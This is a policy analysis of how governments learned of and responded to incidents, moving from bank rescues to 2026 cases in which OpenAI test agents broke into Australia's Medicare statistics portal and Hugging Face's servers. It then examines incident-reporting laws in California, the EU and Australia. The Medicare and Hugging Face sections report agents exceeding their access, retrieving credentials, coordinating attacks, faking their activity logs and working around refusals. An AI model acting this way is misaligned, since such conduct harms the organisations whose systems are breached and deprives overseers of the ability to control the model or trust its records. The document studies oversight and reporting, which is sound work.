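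Reorganisation added to the strain on supervisors, who were dealing with problems at the Co-operative Bank while the new regulator was taking shape. Evidence to MPs, published by UK Parliament, called this "a rather chaotic environment" in which to build a supervisory business.

The clearest sign that the new powers work is the sale of Silicon Valley Bank's British subsidiary in March 2023. When the parent bank failed in the United States, the Bank of England consulted the Treasury and the regulators and, over a weekend, used its powers under the 2009 act to sell the subsidiary to HSBC for £1. The authorities were able to announce the buyer on Monday morning, and customers kept access to their money. This case was easier than Northern Rock because the subsidiary was much smaller, mostly served businesses and attracted a strong buyer. One success also doesn't show whether the duty to coordinate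 helped, or whether the power to sell a bank quickly would have been enough.

### Waiting for approval and waiting for a leader

Everyone in the American case knew that the FDA decided whether a laboratory could use a test, and the FDA acted quickly when applications arrived. Its reviewers were ready while the CDC was still gathering data on the repair, which is good evidence that having to finish one step before starting the next was a cause of delay. But testing remained limited after the FDA changed its rules, so the wait for approval cannot explain the whole shortage. Earlier news from the laboratories and a second test in reserve would have helped the FDA more than clearer authority. A regulator that relied on a single AI safety institute's evaluation would face the same problem if that evaluation turned out to be wrong.

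The British authorities, by contrast, had about a month's warning and had decided to lend, but nobody was clearly responsible for turning that decision into a finished plan. Naming a leader in advance could have helped with the announcement, though Britain would still have lacked a law on failing banks. A leader would have done little for American laboratories that were waiting for samples.

The United States and Britain each already had a body where officials from the separate agencies met. The American task force was not responsible for making tests, so it could meet every week without anyone having to ask what would happen if the CDC's kit failed. The British officials were responsible for the rescue but had not prepared the guarantee that eventually ended the queues.

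## The OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare portal

In 2026 the Australian government learned that an AI agent had got into one of its websites 83 days earlier. It found out from the company that had been running the agent. In the Northern Rock case, by contrast, the British authorities knew about the bank's trouble weeks before its customers did.

The company was OpenAI, the American maker of ChatGPT, and the website was the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme, run by the agency Services Australia. Researchers use the site to look up totals, such as spending on medicines. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said it held no individual claims, bank details or medical histories, according to the Cyprus Mail.

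OpenAI had asked an experimental model to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions. OpenAI never intended to release the model, which lacked the full safeguards of its public products. The agent gained unauthorised access to the Medicare portal and retrieved non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed anyone's medical records, according to its statement in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026).

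What officials did next is unusually well documented. On 23 November, the minister for government services, Katy Gallagher, released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages to parliament after a request from Senator Fatima Payman. Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine, arranged them into a chronology.

### From the intrusion to the institute

Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the intrusion 92 days after it happened. OpenAI was responsible for 83 of those days.

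| Date in 2026 (eastern Australian time) | What happened | Days since the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September, 2.42am | OpenAI emails a public mailbox at Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12pm | The agency's cyber staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness, tell the Australian Signals Directorate at 5.26pm and have the portal offline at 6pm | 88 |
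| 17 September | The agency briefs Gallagher's advisers | 90 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute learn of it | 92 |
| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, tells the public | 97 |

Some accounts, including The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), date the intrusion to 18 June. Both dates can be right, because the intrusion happened between four and five in the morning in eastern Australia, when it was still the previous day in California.

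OpenAI found the intrusion during a review of old test runs that it began after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. It had recorded the incident by 12 August, so discovery took at most 54 days, and the company then waited at least 29 days before writing to Services Australia. It spent those weeks "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, gave much the same reason to a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. But he added that the company had learned "it is better to inform even with partial information", as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reported.

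The choice of mailbox added a little more delay. Services Australia set it up for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public, and staff said they checked it in a "daily sweep". A daily check should have found the email within 24 hours, but this one took almost 36. OpenAI had better contacts than a public mailbox. Marles had met its chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the notice, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

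### Checking first

Services Australia's cyber team saw the emailed report on a Friday afternoon. On Monday it began checking whether the report was true and started repairs. Analysts worked on it overnight, and on Tuesday the agency's penetration testers, who try to break into its systems, helped confirm the weakness. Managers then agreed to take the portal offline. It went down 34 minutes after Services Australia told the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the intelligence agency that also handles cyber defence.

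Cyber responders often act on partial evidence, but this team did not close the portal until it had proof. Waiting was defensible, because a public mailbox probably receives many mistaken reports and an agency can't shut down a service for each one. But this report came from the security team at OpenAI, whose model had got in, and that team offered supporting evidence. Closing a statistics website for a weekend would have inconvenienced some researchers and very few other people.

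OpenAI and Services Australia therefore both delayed telling others until they had checked the facts. OpenAI took at least 29 days, and Services Australia took about four days after reading the email.

The agency rated the incident low in impact, and the rating seems to have depended heavily on what OpenAI had told it. OpenAI wrote in its email that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records, personal information or credentials. Officials repeated this in a written submission to Gallagher on 18 September and added that there was no evidence that "data" had been accessed. This went further than the email, since OpenAI had reported that its model read parts of internal files. Ten days later, in the statement that IT-Online reproduced, OpenAI said that the model had retrieved credentials.

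On the day of the submission, Services Australia staff were still checking the logs for anything the agent had done that OpenAI had not mentioned. But the officials gave the minister a reassuring summary before that work was complete, and the low rating meant nobody had a reason to involve others.

According to the submission to Gallagher, the incident also had no regulatory implications. This was a defensible description of the law, because Australia had no AI regulator and there was no sign that personal data had leaked, but it soon looked like poor advice to a minister. Within a week Albanese had set up a taskforce to consider law enforcement and new legislation, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

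### "No"

On the afternoon of Saturday 19 September, someone in Gallagher's office texted Garrett McDonald, the chief information security officer of Services Australia, to ask, "Has the agency engaged AI safety institute in this?" McDonald replied, "No. The initial effort has been on verification, mitigation and hunt". (Hunting here means searching systems for other traces of an intruder.) He said he was happy to contact the institute the following week. The minister's office suggested sending the institute some advice on Monday, "as we will get asked when they were advised".

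Soon afterwards, and before Monday, the institute's general manager, Kate Conroy, contacted McDonald. She may have heard through ministers, since Gallagher's team told Tim Ayres's office that day, and the institute is part of his department.

The correspondence that Information Age published mentions no rule requiring Services Australia to tell the institute about an incident involving AI. The institute had opened only early that year, so it would be involved in a response only if someone thought to include it. The person who thought to include it was worried about a question that journalists or senators might ask later.

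The National Cyber Security Coordinator, Lieutenant General Michelle McGuinness, and the National Office of Cyber Security learned of the incident on the same Saturday as the AI specialists. The Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Securing our future* (2026) lists the creation of her post among the main achievements of the country's cyber strategy. Since the cyber team also took more than a week to tell the coordinator, unfamiliarity with AI cannot be the whole reason it was late in telling the AI specialists. The low rating is a better explanation, because it applies to both delays.

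The delay in telling the institute also looks more like a result of how McDonald ordered the work than of a turf dispute. He put the institute after the cyber work, although a short note would hardly have taken anyone away from that work. He showed no wish to keep the institute out, and nobody seems to have refused it anything. Professional norms probably affected the order, since cyber responders learn to start with verification, mitigation and hunting, none of which involves asking why a model behaved as it did. An instruction to copy the institute into any notice from an AI company would have been enough to prevent the delay.

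Some evidence suggests that officials had an incentive to keep the matter quiet. OpenAI had just published a framework for disclosing misaligned behaviour by its models, meaning actions their users did not intend. The Indian Express' *An OpenAI agent hacked an Australian government website. Why does it matter?* noted that the six cases released with the framework did not include the Australian incident. Gallagher's staff worried that the company would announce the Medicare case before the government was ready, and McDonald planned to ask it to publish nothing without mutual agreement. Officials with this worry may prefer to tell fewer people, but none of the published messages shows anyone withholding the news from the institute for that reason.

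### How far the agencies failed

The portal was offline on the fifth day after OpenAI's email, four days before the institute heard of it, so the missed contact with the institute did not delay containment. When the email arrived, the portal had already been open for 83 days since the intrusion, and telling every Australian body immediately would not have changed that.

Those 83 days also reflect badly on Services Australia, whose own systems had not detected the agent. Kwon agreed at the hearing that the breach might never have come to light without his company's email. Albanese promised that the investigation would examine why government systems had failed to detect it. Better coordination between Australian agencies could not have helped, because none of them had detected the intrusion.

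Poor basic security is a plausible explanation for that part of the failure. The portal was an old system, and Gallagher has since asked for its data to be moved to a newer, better-protected government site. In 2024 the national auditor found the design of Services Australia's procedures for handling cyber incidents only "partly effective", according to IDM's *ANAO Report finds Cybersecurity shortcomings*. iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* reported that earlier in 2026 the Department of Home Affairs gave agencies binding advice to fix long-neglected basics, because AI was shortening the time attackers need from days to hours. Neither article discusses this portal, so they are evidence of a general weakness but don't establish the cause in this case.

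The same advice makes the four days between reading the email and closing the portal look more worrying. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, later said that weaknesses are usually exploited about ten hours after they are discovered. This agent was looking for statistics, but someone with worse intentions who found the same weakness could have used it over the weekend, while the email waited to be validated on Monday.

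The government's first account was also too reassuring. At the press conference on 24 September, Marles said the agents' contacts with three other public bodies appeared to have been "entirely normal" and to have involved only public information. In a fuller statement days later, OpenAI supported his account of the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, though it mentioned failed attempts to get past access controls there. It was less clear about the other two. A crime statistics system in New South Wales had returned operational logs and configuration files, and OpenAI could not say how much of the material from the Victorian health department should have been accessible.

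### What earlier notice could have added

If McDonald had told the institute on Monday 14 September, when he first warned other executives in his agency, it would have had five more days. It probably couldn't have closed the portal any sooner, and would have helped most by asking OpenAI different questions.

An institute responsible for the technology as a whole might first have asked where else the model had been. Services Australia had good reason to concentrate on its own server, but the institute would have had more reason to ask about other agencies. OpenAI's review had picked up the activity at all four Australian bodies by mid-August. With a few days' start, the institute might have noticed, before Marles spoke publicly about the New South Wales and Victorian cases, that they were uncertain.

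The institute could also have asked about the model's behaviour. Officials needed to know whether OpenAI was still running it, whether it had often worked around refusals in other tests, and whether models already on sale did the same. The institute's staff could have joined the briefing OpenAI had offered the agency's security teams, then suggested signs of similar behaviour for other departments to look for in their logs.

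All of this is conjecture, and the institute might have had nothing to add after reading the notice from Services Australia. The institute was a few months old and had no legal right to an answer. In November, the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers and so has an interest in the matter, asked where the people qualified to test models and investigate incidents would come from.

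The tabled documents cannot settle the point. They record emails and text messages, so they would not show an early telephone call, and they cannot show what the institute would have done with five more days. The government's Rapid Review of the incident may have looked into this, but ministers published only its recommendations, and Albanese suggested that national security was the reason. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) explains that the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet ran the review with Services Australia, ASD, the coordinator, the institute and the Office of AI. Several of the reviewers were therefore assessing their own conduct. Marles said the report showed that Australia's cyber agencies were among the best in the world, but outsiders cannot check this.

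### The planned regulator

Australia had decided to legislate on AI before it knew about the intrusion. In July, *AI in Australia's interests* (Albanese, Ayres and Charlton) promised national standards. Much of the safety content in those standards came from the Medicare case.

On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of the Rapid Review. The same day it announced that it would legislate six duties for frontier AI companies that want to operate in Australia. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), an analysis by an Australian law firm, lists them. Companies would have to:

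- keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment
- identify and manage serious risks from their models
- allow independent evaluation of the models
- notify the government rapidly of incidents
- maintain and publish a safety and security framework
- respond to updated standards and rules as the technology changes

A new regulator would enforce the duties with "significant penalties", and the AI Safety Institute would supply the technical expertise. Officials said the institute would carry out the independent assessments, according to Information Age. This would give the institute a partner that can compel a company to answer, which it lacked in September. It would also create another handover, because the regulator would have to act on findings from a body where its own staff may not work.

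The duty to control security during development matters here because OpenAI never released the model that got into the portal. A law that applied only to products on the Australian market would not have covered it. But Albanese did not directly answer when a reporter asked whether the June incident would have breached the proposed law.

News reports have sometimes overstated what the government has done. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* quotes Albanese as saying that the recommendations include mandatory reporting by AI companies. The third recommendation, as Bot Mutiny quotes it, is only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting with time limits. The ministers made a firmer promise in their announcement, but they don't expect to introduce a bill until 2027.

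A parliamentary committee on AI made more detailed proposals. Its Labor chair and Liberal deputy chair sent Albanese early advice on 12 October, which included independent audits and early ASD access to new models trained in Australia, according to UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*. The committee's final report made 46 recommendations. Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026) describes proposals for clear reporting deadlines, more money for the institute, and evaluators who would work inside AI laboratories with employee-like access. Companies that train models abroad might satisfy the rules through tests by other countries' institutes.

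| Proposal | How far it had got by early December 2026 | Still undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory incident reports | Ministers promised legislation | What counts as an incident, and the deadline |
| Independent evaluation | Ministers promised legislation | How evaluators would get access without exposing trade secrets |
| A new regulator | Ministers promised legislation | The size of penalties and whether they would reach directors |
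| Limited-use protection | Ministers accepted a recommendation to explore it | Whether the bill will include it |
| An offence of failing to prevent harm by a model | Ministers accepted a recommendation to consider it | Whether to create it |
| Evaluators inside laboratories | The committee recommended them | Whether the government will agree |

None of these proposals was law, and it was unclear whether existing law covered the intrusion. The police said they had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation, which is a narrower claim than Head Topics' report that the agent had broken no current law. Australian law does prohibit computer intrusions, and Maurice Chiodo, an Australian mathematician at Cambridge, argued that governments should try enforcing such laws before writing new ones. It may be hard to prove what a company knew, and Burke said nobody should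 be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

If the law had required notice within 72 hours of discovery, OpenAI would have had to write by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did but still 57 days after the intrusion. A deadline that starts at discovery also gives a company a reason to search less carefully, because it would then have less to report. Searching can also be expensive. OpenAI told Australians that it was spending more than US$500,000 a day searching its past runs for similar incidents. The duty to manage risks would therefore have to include a duty to look for them.

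The proposed reporting duty also does not specify which office would receive a company's notice or who would pass it to the institute. It would require the company to notify "the Australian Government", which OpenAI arguably did when it wrote to Services Australia.

### Protecting companies that report

Limited-use protection means that information reported to an authority may not be used to penalise the body that reported it. Australia already has such protections for some cyber reports. The Rapid Review's fourth recommendation is that the government explore similar protections for AI incidents and near misses. Under the parliamentary committee's proposal, regulators could not base penalties on what companies must tell certain authorities about possible unauthorised activity, but they could still impose penalties based on independent investigations.

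A hypothetical example shows why this might help. Suppose an intrusion carries a fine of 10 units and the government has a 0.2 chance of discovering it unaided. A company that reports the intrusion pays 10, while one that stays silent expects to pay 0.2 × 10 = 2, plus 0.2 times any extra fine for concealment. A company that cares only about fines will therefore report only if the extra fine exceeds 40 units, four times the fine for the intrusion.

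If limited-use protection leaves the regulator with a 0.3 chance of proving its case from other evidence, reporting costs the company 3 units on average, and an extra fine of just over 5 units is enough to make it report. The size of the fine matters if Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, is right that AI companies are so rich that it is "almost impossible to fine them enough".

The Medicare case fits the first part of the example well, because the government was unlikely to discover the intrusion on its own. It also exposes a problem with the protection. OpenAI did not supply the agency's server logs, but the agency examined them because of OpenAI's email. If a regulator may use the logs, a company that reports an intrusion leads the regulator to evidence against itself. If the regulator may not use them, a company could avoid any penalty for a serious intrusion by promptly sending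 one email. The bill's drafters would have to choose one of these rules or a compromise between them.

There is less reason to think that limited-use protection would have led OpenAI to send its email sooner. Kwon said the company had waited because it wanted more facts, and he did not mention fear of punishment. A lawyer might have advised him to say this, but if his account is true, a firm deadline and permission to send an incomplete report would have done more. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI offered to help develop ways for AI developers and governments to disclose such incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic told the committee that they would welcome mandatory reporting.

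## The Hugging Face intrusion and the rules on reporting AI incidents

Australia had no rule on reporting AI incidents when OpenAI's agent got into the Medicare portal. California and the European Union had such rules in July 2026, when other OpenAI agents broke into a private company, but the rules differed on whether anyone had to report the break-in.

The company was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software weaknesses, and some of the agents got onto the internet and into Hugging Face's servers, apparently to find the answers to the test. About 1,200 agents found a message board where they could communicate, and about 700 joined the attack, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reported that Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions.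 Anthropic then checked more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which its Claude models had entered other organisations' systems.

### How the authorities found out

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to OpenAI's technical report. On 31 July, European Commission officials told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed the Commission of their incidents "before they become public" (The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*).

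The officials did not say when OpenAI notified the Commission. OpenAI went public some days before Anthropic did on 30 July, so the notice must have arrived between 20 and 30 July. The exact day matters because OpenAI has signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which gives a company five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that its model was involved. A notice on 22 July would have met that deadline, but one on 28 July would have been late. The officials also described private contacts with more information to follow, which may not have amounted to a formal report.

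The Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers two days after the officials spoke. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, it sent developers its first formal requests for information on 29 August, but it has not named the recipients. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Hardwareluxx's summary of that report, the Commission found the companies' voluntary accounts insufficient and asked about security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models in use. The August requests covered the same subjects, so both reports probably describe the same requests. At that point the Commission had not found any breach of the law.

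California's officials had no report from OpenAI because they did not think their law required one. On 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) told a legislative hearing that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold". Attorney General Rob Bonta could still investigate under other laws. He announced an inquiry, and in November he sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

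In Britain, the Information Commissioner's Office said in early August that it was aware of the hacking incidents and "monitoring developments closely" (ITPro's *Reports*). It already had regular supervisory contact with both companies. As a data-protection regulator, it would have a clear legal role only if the agents had reached personal data.

No US federal law requires AI companies to report dangerous incidents, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). Members of Congress demanded records from OpenAI but got little, Mission Local reported, and Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry in September. On 30 September, an official at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other laboratories. Axios reported that this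 investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed the intrusion.

### Three reporting rules

California's rule is part of Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which was signed in 2025. The EU's AI Act has two reporting rules. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, which in practice means frontier models, and Article 73 covers AI systems for uses the Act classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants.

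| | SB 53 | Article 55 | Article 73 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of frontier models | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers of high-risk systems |
| To whom | Cal OES | The AI Office and, "as appropriate", national authorities | The market surveillance authority in the country where the incident happened |
| How fast | 15 days; 24 hours for an imminent threat to life | "Without undue delay"; 5 days for a serious cyber breach under the voluntary code | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the gravest cases |
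| Threshold | Mostly death, injury or catastrophe | Death or serious harm to health, infrastructure, rights, property or the environment; the Commission adds serious cyber breaches | The same kinds of harm, without the Commission's addition |
| In force | Since January 2026 | Since August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 | Little practical effect before December 2027 |
| The July intrusion | Not reportable, according to Cal OES | Probably reportable | Not covered |

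A California State Assembly analysis of July 2025 describes the 24-hour rule, which was kept in the final law. According to the law firm O'Melveny, the penalty under SB 53 is up to $1 million per violation. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes the wording of Article 55. *EU AI Act Serious Incident Reporting*, a practical guide for companies, is the source for the Article 73 deadlines.

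Article 73 would not have applied to the intrusion even if it had been fully in effect, because OpenAI was testing agents in-house. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) explains that the article requires providers to report serious incidents arising from the use of their high-risk systems. The EU has also postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on Article 73 does not cover Article 55, so companies have to look elsewhere for guidance on reporting incidents that involve models.

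### Why California's threshold was not met

SB 53 lists four kinds of "critical safety incident". LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, published with a set of proposed amendments to the Californian law, explains why an escaped agent can fall outside all of them. (LawAI is a research institute that studies law and AI.)

The theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and the loss of control over a model each count only if they cause death or bodily injury. A third category covers catastrophic harm, meaning at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. There are no reports that the intrusion hurt anyone or caused damage on that scale, so Snow's answer is easy to defend for these three categories.

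The fourth category, deception, is closer to what happened. Developers must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if the behaviour "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Some of OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. The law exempts deception during a test designed to provoke it, but OpenAI was testing hacking, so the exemption arguably does not apply. OpenAI and Cal OES would then have had to decide whether fake logs and a break-in made a catastrophe materially more likely. LawAI thinks developers can't make this judgement with confidence. A company that is unsure has an obvious reason to decide it need not report.

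SB 53 also covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. OpenAI has not published enough to show whether the internal model mainly responsible for the intrusion was trained with that many. LawAI expects that more efficient training will soon produce models that are more capable than today's frontier models but fall below that threshold, so the law would not cover them.

The high threshold was a political choice. In 2024 Newsom vetoed a tougher bill, SB 1047, which would have required outside audits and a means of shutting models down. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes SB 53 as a compromise that required transparency instead. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that the earlier one would have covered the intrusion, though he was running for Congress at the time and had reason to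 say so. Legislators wrote the definition and Cal OES only applied it, so the threshold does not come from any habit emergency managers may have of measuring an event by its deaths and damage.

Newsom changed course after the intrusion. On 18 September he signed California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which directed state agencies to consult experts on stronger laws. Their tasks included updating the definition to cover loss-of-control incidents such as the Hugging Face attack.

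### A wider reading in Brussels

Article 55 of the AI Act could easily have produced the same result as SB 53. Legislators wrote the Act's definition of a serious incident before they added rules for general-purpose models, and they never adapted it. LawAI finds that, of the listed harms, only "serious harm to property" could plausibly fit the intrusion. Property here seems to mean physical objects, and the agents did not damage any.

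The Commission's guidelines address this by treating serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model as serious incidents. Their examples include cyberattacks and "(self-)exfiltration", in which a model's weights leave a secure environment. LawAI points out that a model that can copy itself out can be the attacker as well as the victim, so the guidelines can also cover a model's attack on another company. This reading seems right, but the guidelines do not bind the courts.

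The AI Act's scope is a harder problem, because the Act mainly covers models on the European market and the internal model mainly responsible for the attack was never meant for release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, went on sale on 9 July, after the incident had begun but before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems. LawAI argues that Sol's part in the attack was enough to bring the whole event under the Act. If so, OpenAI would also have had to report on the internal model, because a report that omitted it would hardly contain the "relevant information" that Article 55 requires.

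Other lawyers doubt that the Act applies, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). Hardwareluxx notes that the Act generally exempts research and testing before a product launch. A Commission official said it could apply when a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market. No court has ruled on this.

If the next incident involves only unreleased models, LawAI's argument about Sol will not help. OpenAI has also been inconsistent about what it reports. It did not tell the AI Office about an incident in May in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software packages, with hundreds of uploads, some of which tried to steal passwords. It did file a report about agents that had taken over a disused German wiki to exchange messages. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, a Commission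 spokesman would not say when that report arrived. It is therefore impossible to tell whether OpenAI met its duty to report "without undue delay".

OpenAI has said the industry has no established standard for disclosing such behaviour, PYMNTS reported. This is partly an excuse, since Article 55 already applied to the company. But a compliance lawyer comparing the EU and California laws in July could honestly have concluded that OpenAI should notify the EU but had no duty to notify California, its home state.

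### Several inquiries, none of them complete

The AI Office may share what it learns with its American counterparts under Article 78 of the AI Act. Cal OES may pass the incident reports it receives to the federal government and to other state agencies it considers appropriate. Neither is required to do so. The California Legislature also let Cal OES accept a federal reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least about as strict, but there is still no such federal rule.

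The authorities that did make inquiries had different aims. The AI Office wanted to know whether developers were complying with the AI Act, while Bonta was trying to hold OpenAI legally responsible for the attacks. Neither aim required finding out why the agents cooperated or whether another laboratory's models would do the same.

The fullest outside account came from METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations that OpenAI invited to investigate. They could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. According to Mission Local, they also agreed not to investigate how well the company's safeguards and response had worked. Their findings about the agents are still valuable, but an investigator with legal powers would not have had to accept those terms.

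A single form for several agencies would save OpenAI some paperwork, but one of the agencies would still have to take on the investigation.

### What LawAI and GovAI would change

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief that Zaheed Kara wrote for a research organisation on AI governance, appeared on the same day as Newsom's order. Kara points out that the public learned of the recent incidents from companies, researchers and government evaluators, and that the existing reporting laws had not reliably brought them to light. He makes seven proposals for American states and the EU:

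- require reports of near misses
- cover models during training, evaluation and internal use
- require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses
- make it easier to tell which agent did what
- specify which data developers must preserve
- try out "safe harbor" schemes, which protect companies that report early and candidly
- make developers plan and carry out repairs, and share the lessons across the industry

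The first two would have made the biggest difference to how early anyone heard. They would need careful drafting, because by July 2025 there was no agreed definition even of an AI incident, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). If the irregular activity in May had counted as a near miss, a regulator could have known of it about two months before the agents reached Hugging Face, though someone there would still have had to see why it mattered.

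An independent investigation would cover what METR and Redwood had to leave out. Kara notes that the EU does not require one, even after a company reports an incident. Two of his other proposals would help investigators, who can do little when records are missing or logs do not show which agent wrote them.

LawAI's amendments to SB 53 are more specific. A developer would have to report an autonomous cyberattack by a model, a model's escape from its controls, or unauthorised access to unreleased weights, even if no one was harmed. Engineers can observe these events, so the company would not first have to estimate the risk of a catastrophe. The duty would apply to all of a frontier developer's foundation models, including small ones and those still in training. Cal OES could add categories by regulation, without another bill.

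LawAI points out that a developer can satisfy SB 53 with a very brief report. The report must give the date, a "short and plain" account of what happened, the reason the law covers the incident, and whether the model was in internal use. LawAI proposes letting Cal OES compel records and testimony, examine the systems with outside experts, and publish its findings. Cal OES could also send confidential warnings to other developers with the same weakness, which it cannot do under the current law.

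For the EU, LawAI wants the AI Office to clarify the definitions in its guidelines and to cover unreleased models whose actions have a substantial effect in Europe. Under the Code of Practice, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The AI Office could go further by promising to presume good faith when a company reports all its incidents. This would be weaker than a safe harbour, which would protect the company from sanctions, but the office could probably do it without new legislation.

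California's expert panel reached some of the same conclusions in a report published on 16 November. It recommended reporting more kinds of incident and cutting the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours. With a 48-hour deadline counted from 20 July, OpenAI would have had to write to Cal OES by 22 July instead of 4 August. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the proposals would also require Cal OES to investigate after any emergency order to shut down a model. They need legislation, and lawmakers could not introduce new bills until 7 December.

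### The case against wider duties

A Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". The office has a point, because companies often deal with attempted intrusions and misbehaving software, and an emergency agency notified of every incident might miss a serious one.

Anthropic's review found three intrusions in more than 140,000 test runs. If one run in a thousand had also contained something that counted as a near miss, that review alone would have produced about 140 near-miss reports. An official who needed two working days to assess each would spend 280 working days on them, more than a year's work, compared with six days for the three intrusions. A clear rule on which near misses count would therefore matter at least as much as extra staff.

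PulseNet, the American network for tracing foodborne illness, handles many routine reports because they all describe bacterial DNA in a standard form. AI incidents are much less uniform than bacterial DNA, but developers could still use a standard form to record the model, the control it evaded and the system it reached. Cal OES would then need to closely read only the reports that were serious or resembled one another.

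The other objection is that formal reporting duties make companies less candid. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, distinguishes formal incident reports from voluntary exchanges, in which a developer might tell an agency about a worrying ability or an early test result. Engineers may speak more freely in these exchanges than in formal reports, which lawyers will review. Wider duties could also discourage companies from looking for incidents, as Australia's planned deadline might, so LawAI would require them to maintain reasonable detection procedures.

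Bonta's lawsuit could make this worse, since OpenAI had published much of what outsiders know about the attack, and the next company may publish less. But Hugging Face had disclosed the attack before OpenAI identified its own agents, so staying silent might not have protected OpenAI for long.

This case also tested the voluntary approach. OpenAI told the Commission early, published a technical report and let outsiders study its agents. But it excluded its own safeguards and response from their investigation, and a company has the most to lose from being candid about those subjects.

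## The European Union's AI Office and national authorities

The European Commission could question OpenAI about the Hugging Face intrusion because its AI Office supervises the developers of frontier models. National authorities supervise most of the products that companies make with those models, but in November 2026 six of the EU's 27 countries had not named an authority to do it.

### Who supervises what

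The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for AI systems. A system is the product that reaches users, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. Only the Commission, through the AI Office, can enforce the rules on models. Marcelin's briefing for the European Parliament, *Enforcement of the AI Act* (2026), explains that national market surveillance authorities check most systems after they go on sale. These authorities can request documents, evaluate a system and impose fines.

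In July 2026 the EU gave the AI Office sole responsibility for some systems as well. Under the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the office supervises any system made by the developer of its underlying model or by a company in the same corporate group. It also supervises AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. These powers took effect on 2 August, according to Digital Policy Alert.

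| AI system | Who supervises its maker |
|---|---|
| A chatbot from the company that developed its model | AI Office |
| A tool inside a very large online platform | AI Office |
| A recruitment tool that runs on another company's model | National market surveillance authority |
| A medical device that uses AI | National authority for the product, even if the maker developed the model |
| A bank's own system for assessing loans | National authority, usually the financial supervisor |
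| A system that an EU institution runs | European Data Protection Supervisor |

National authorities also remain responsible for supervising AI systems used in critical infrastructure, policing, border control and the courts. They supervise organisations that only use a system, such as employers and hospitals, unless the organisation belongs to the maker's corporate group. The AI Office can therefore supervise a product's maker while a national authority supervises the customer.

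Device regulators will have to apply the AI Act alongside their own product laws. The Commission may relax the Act's requirements where a product law already gives equal protection, and it has until 1 August 2027 to publish guidelines on combining the two. This should save device makers some paperwork, but the regulators' inspectors will need to know which requirements still apply.

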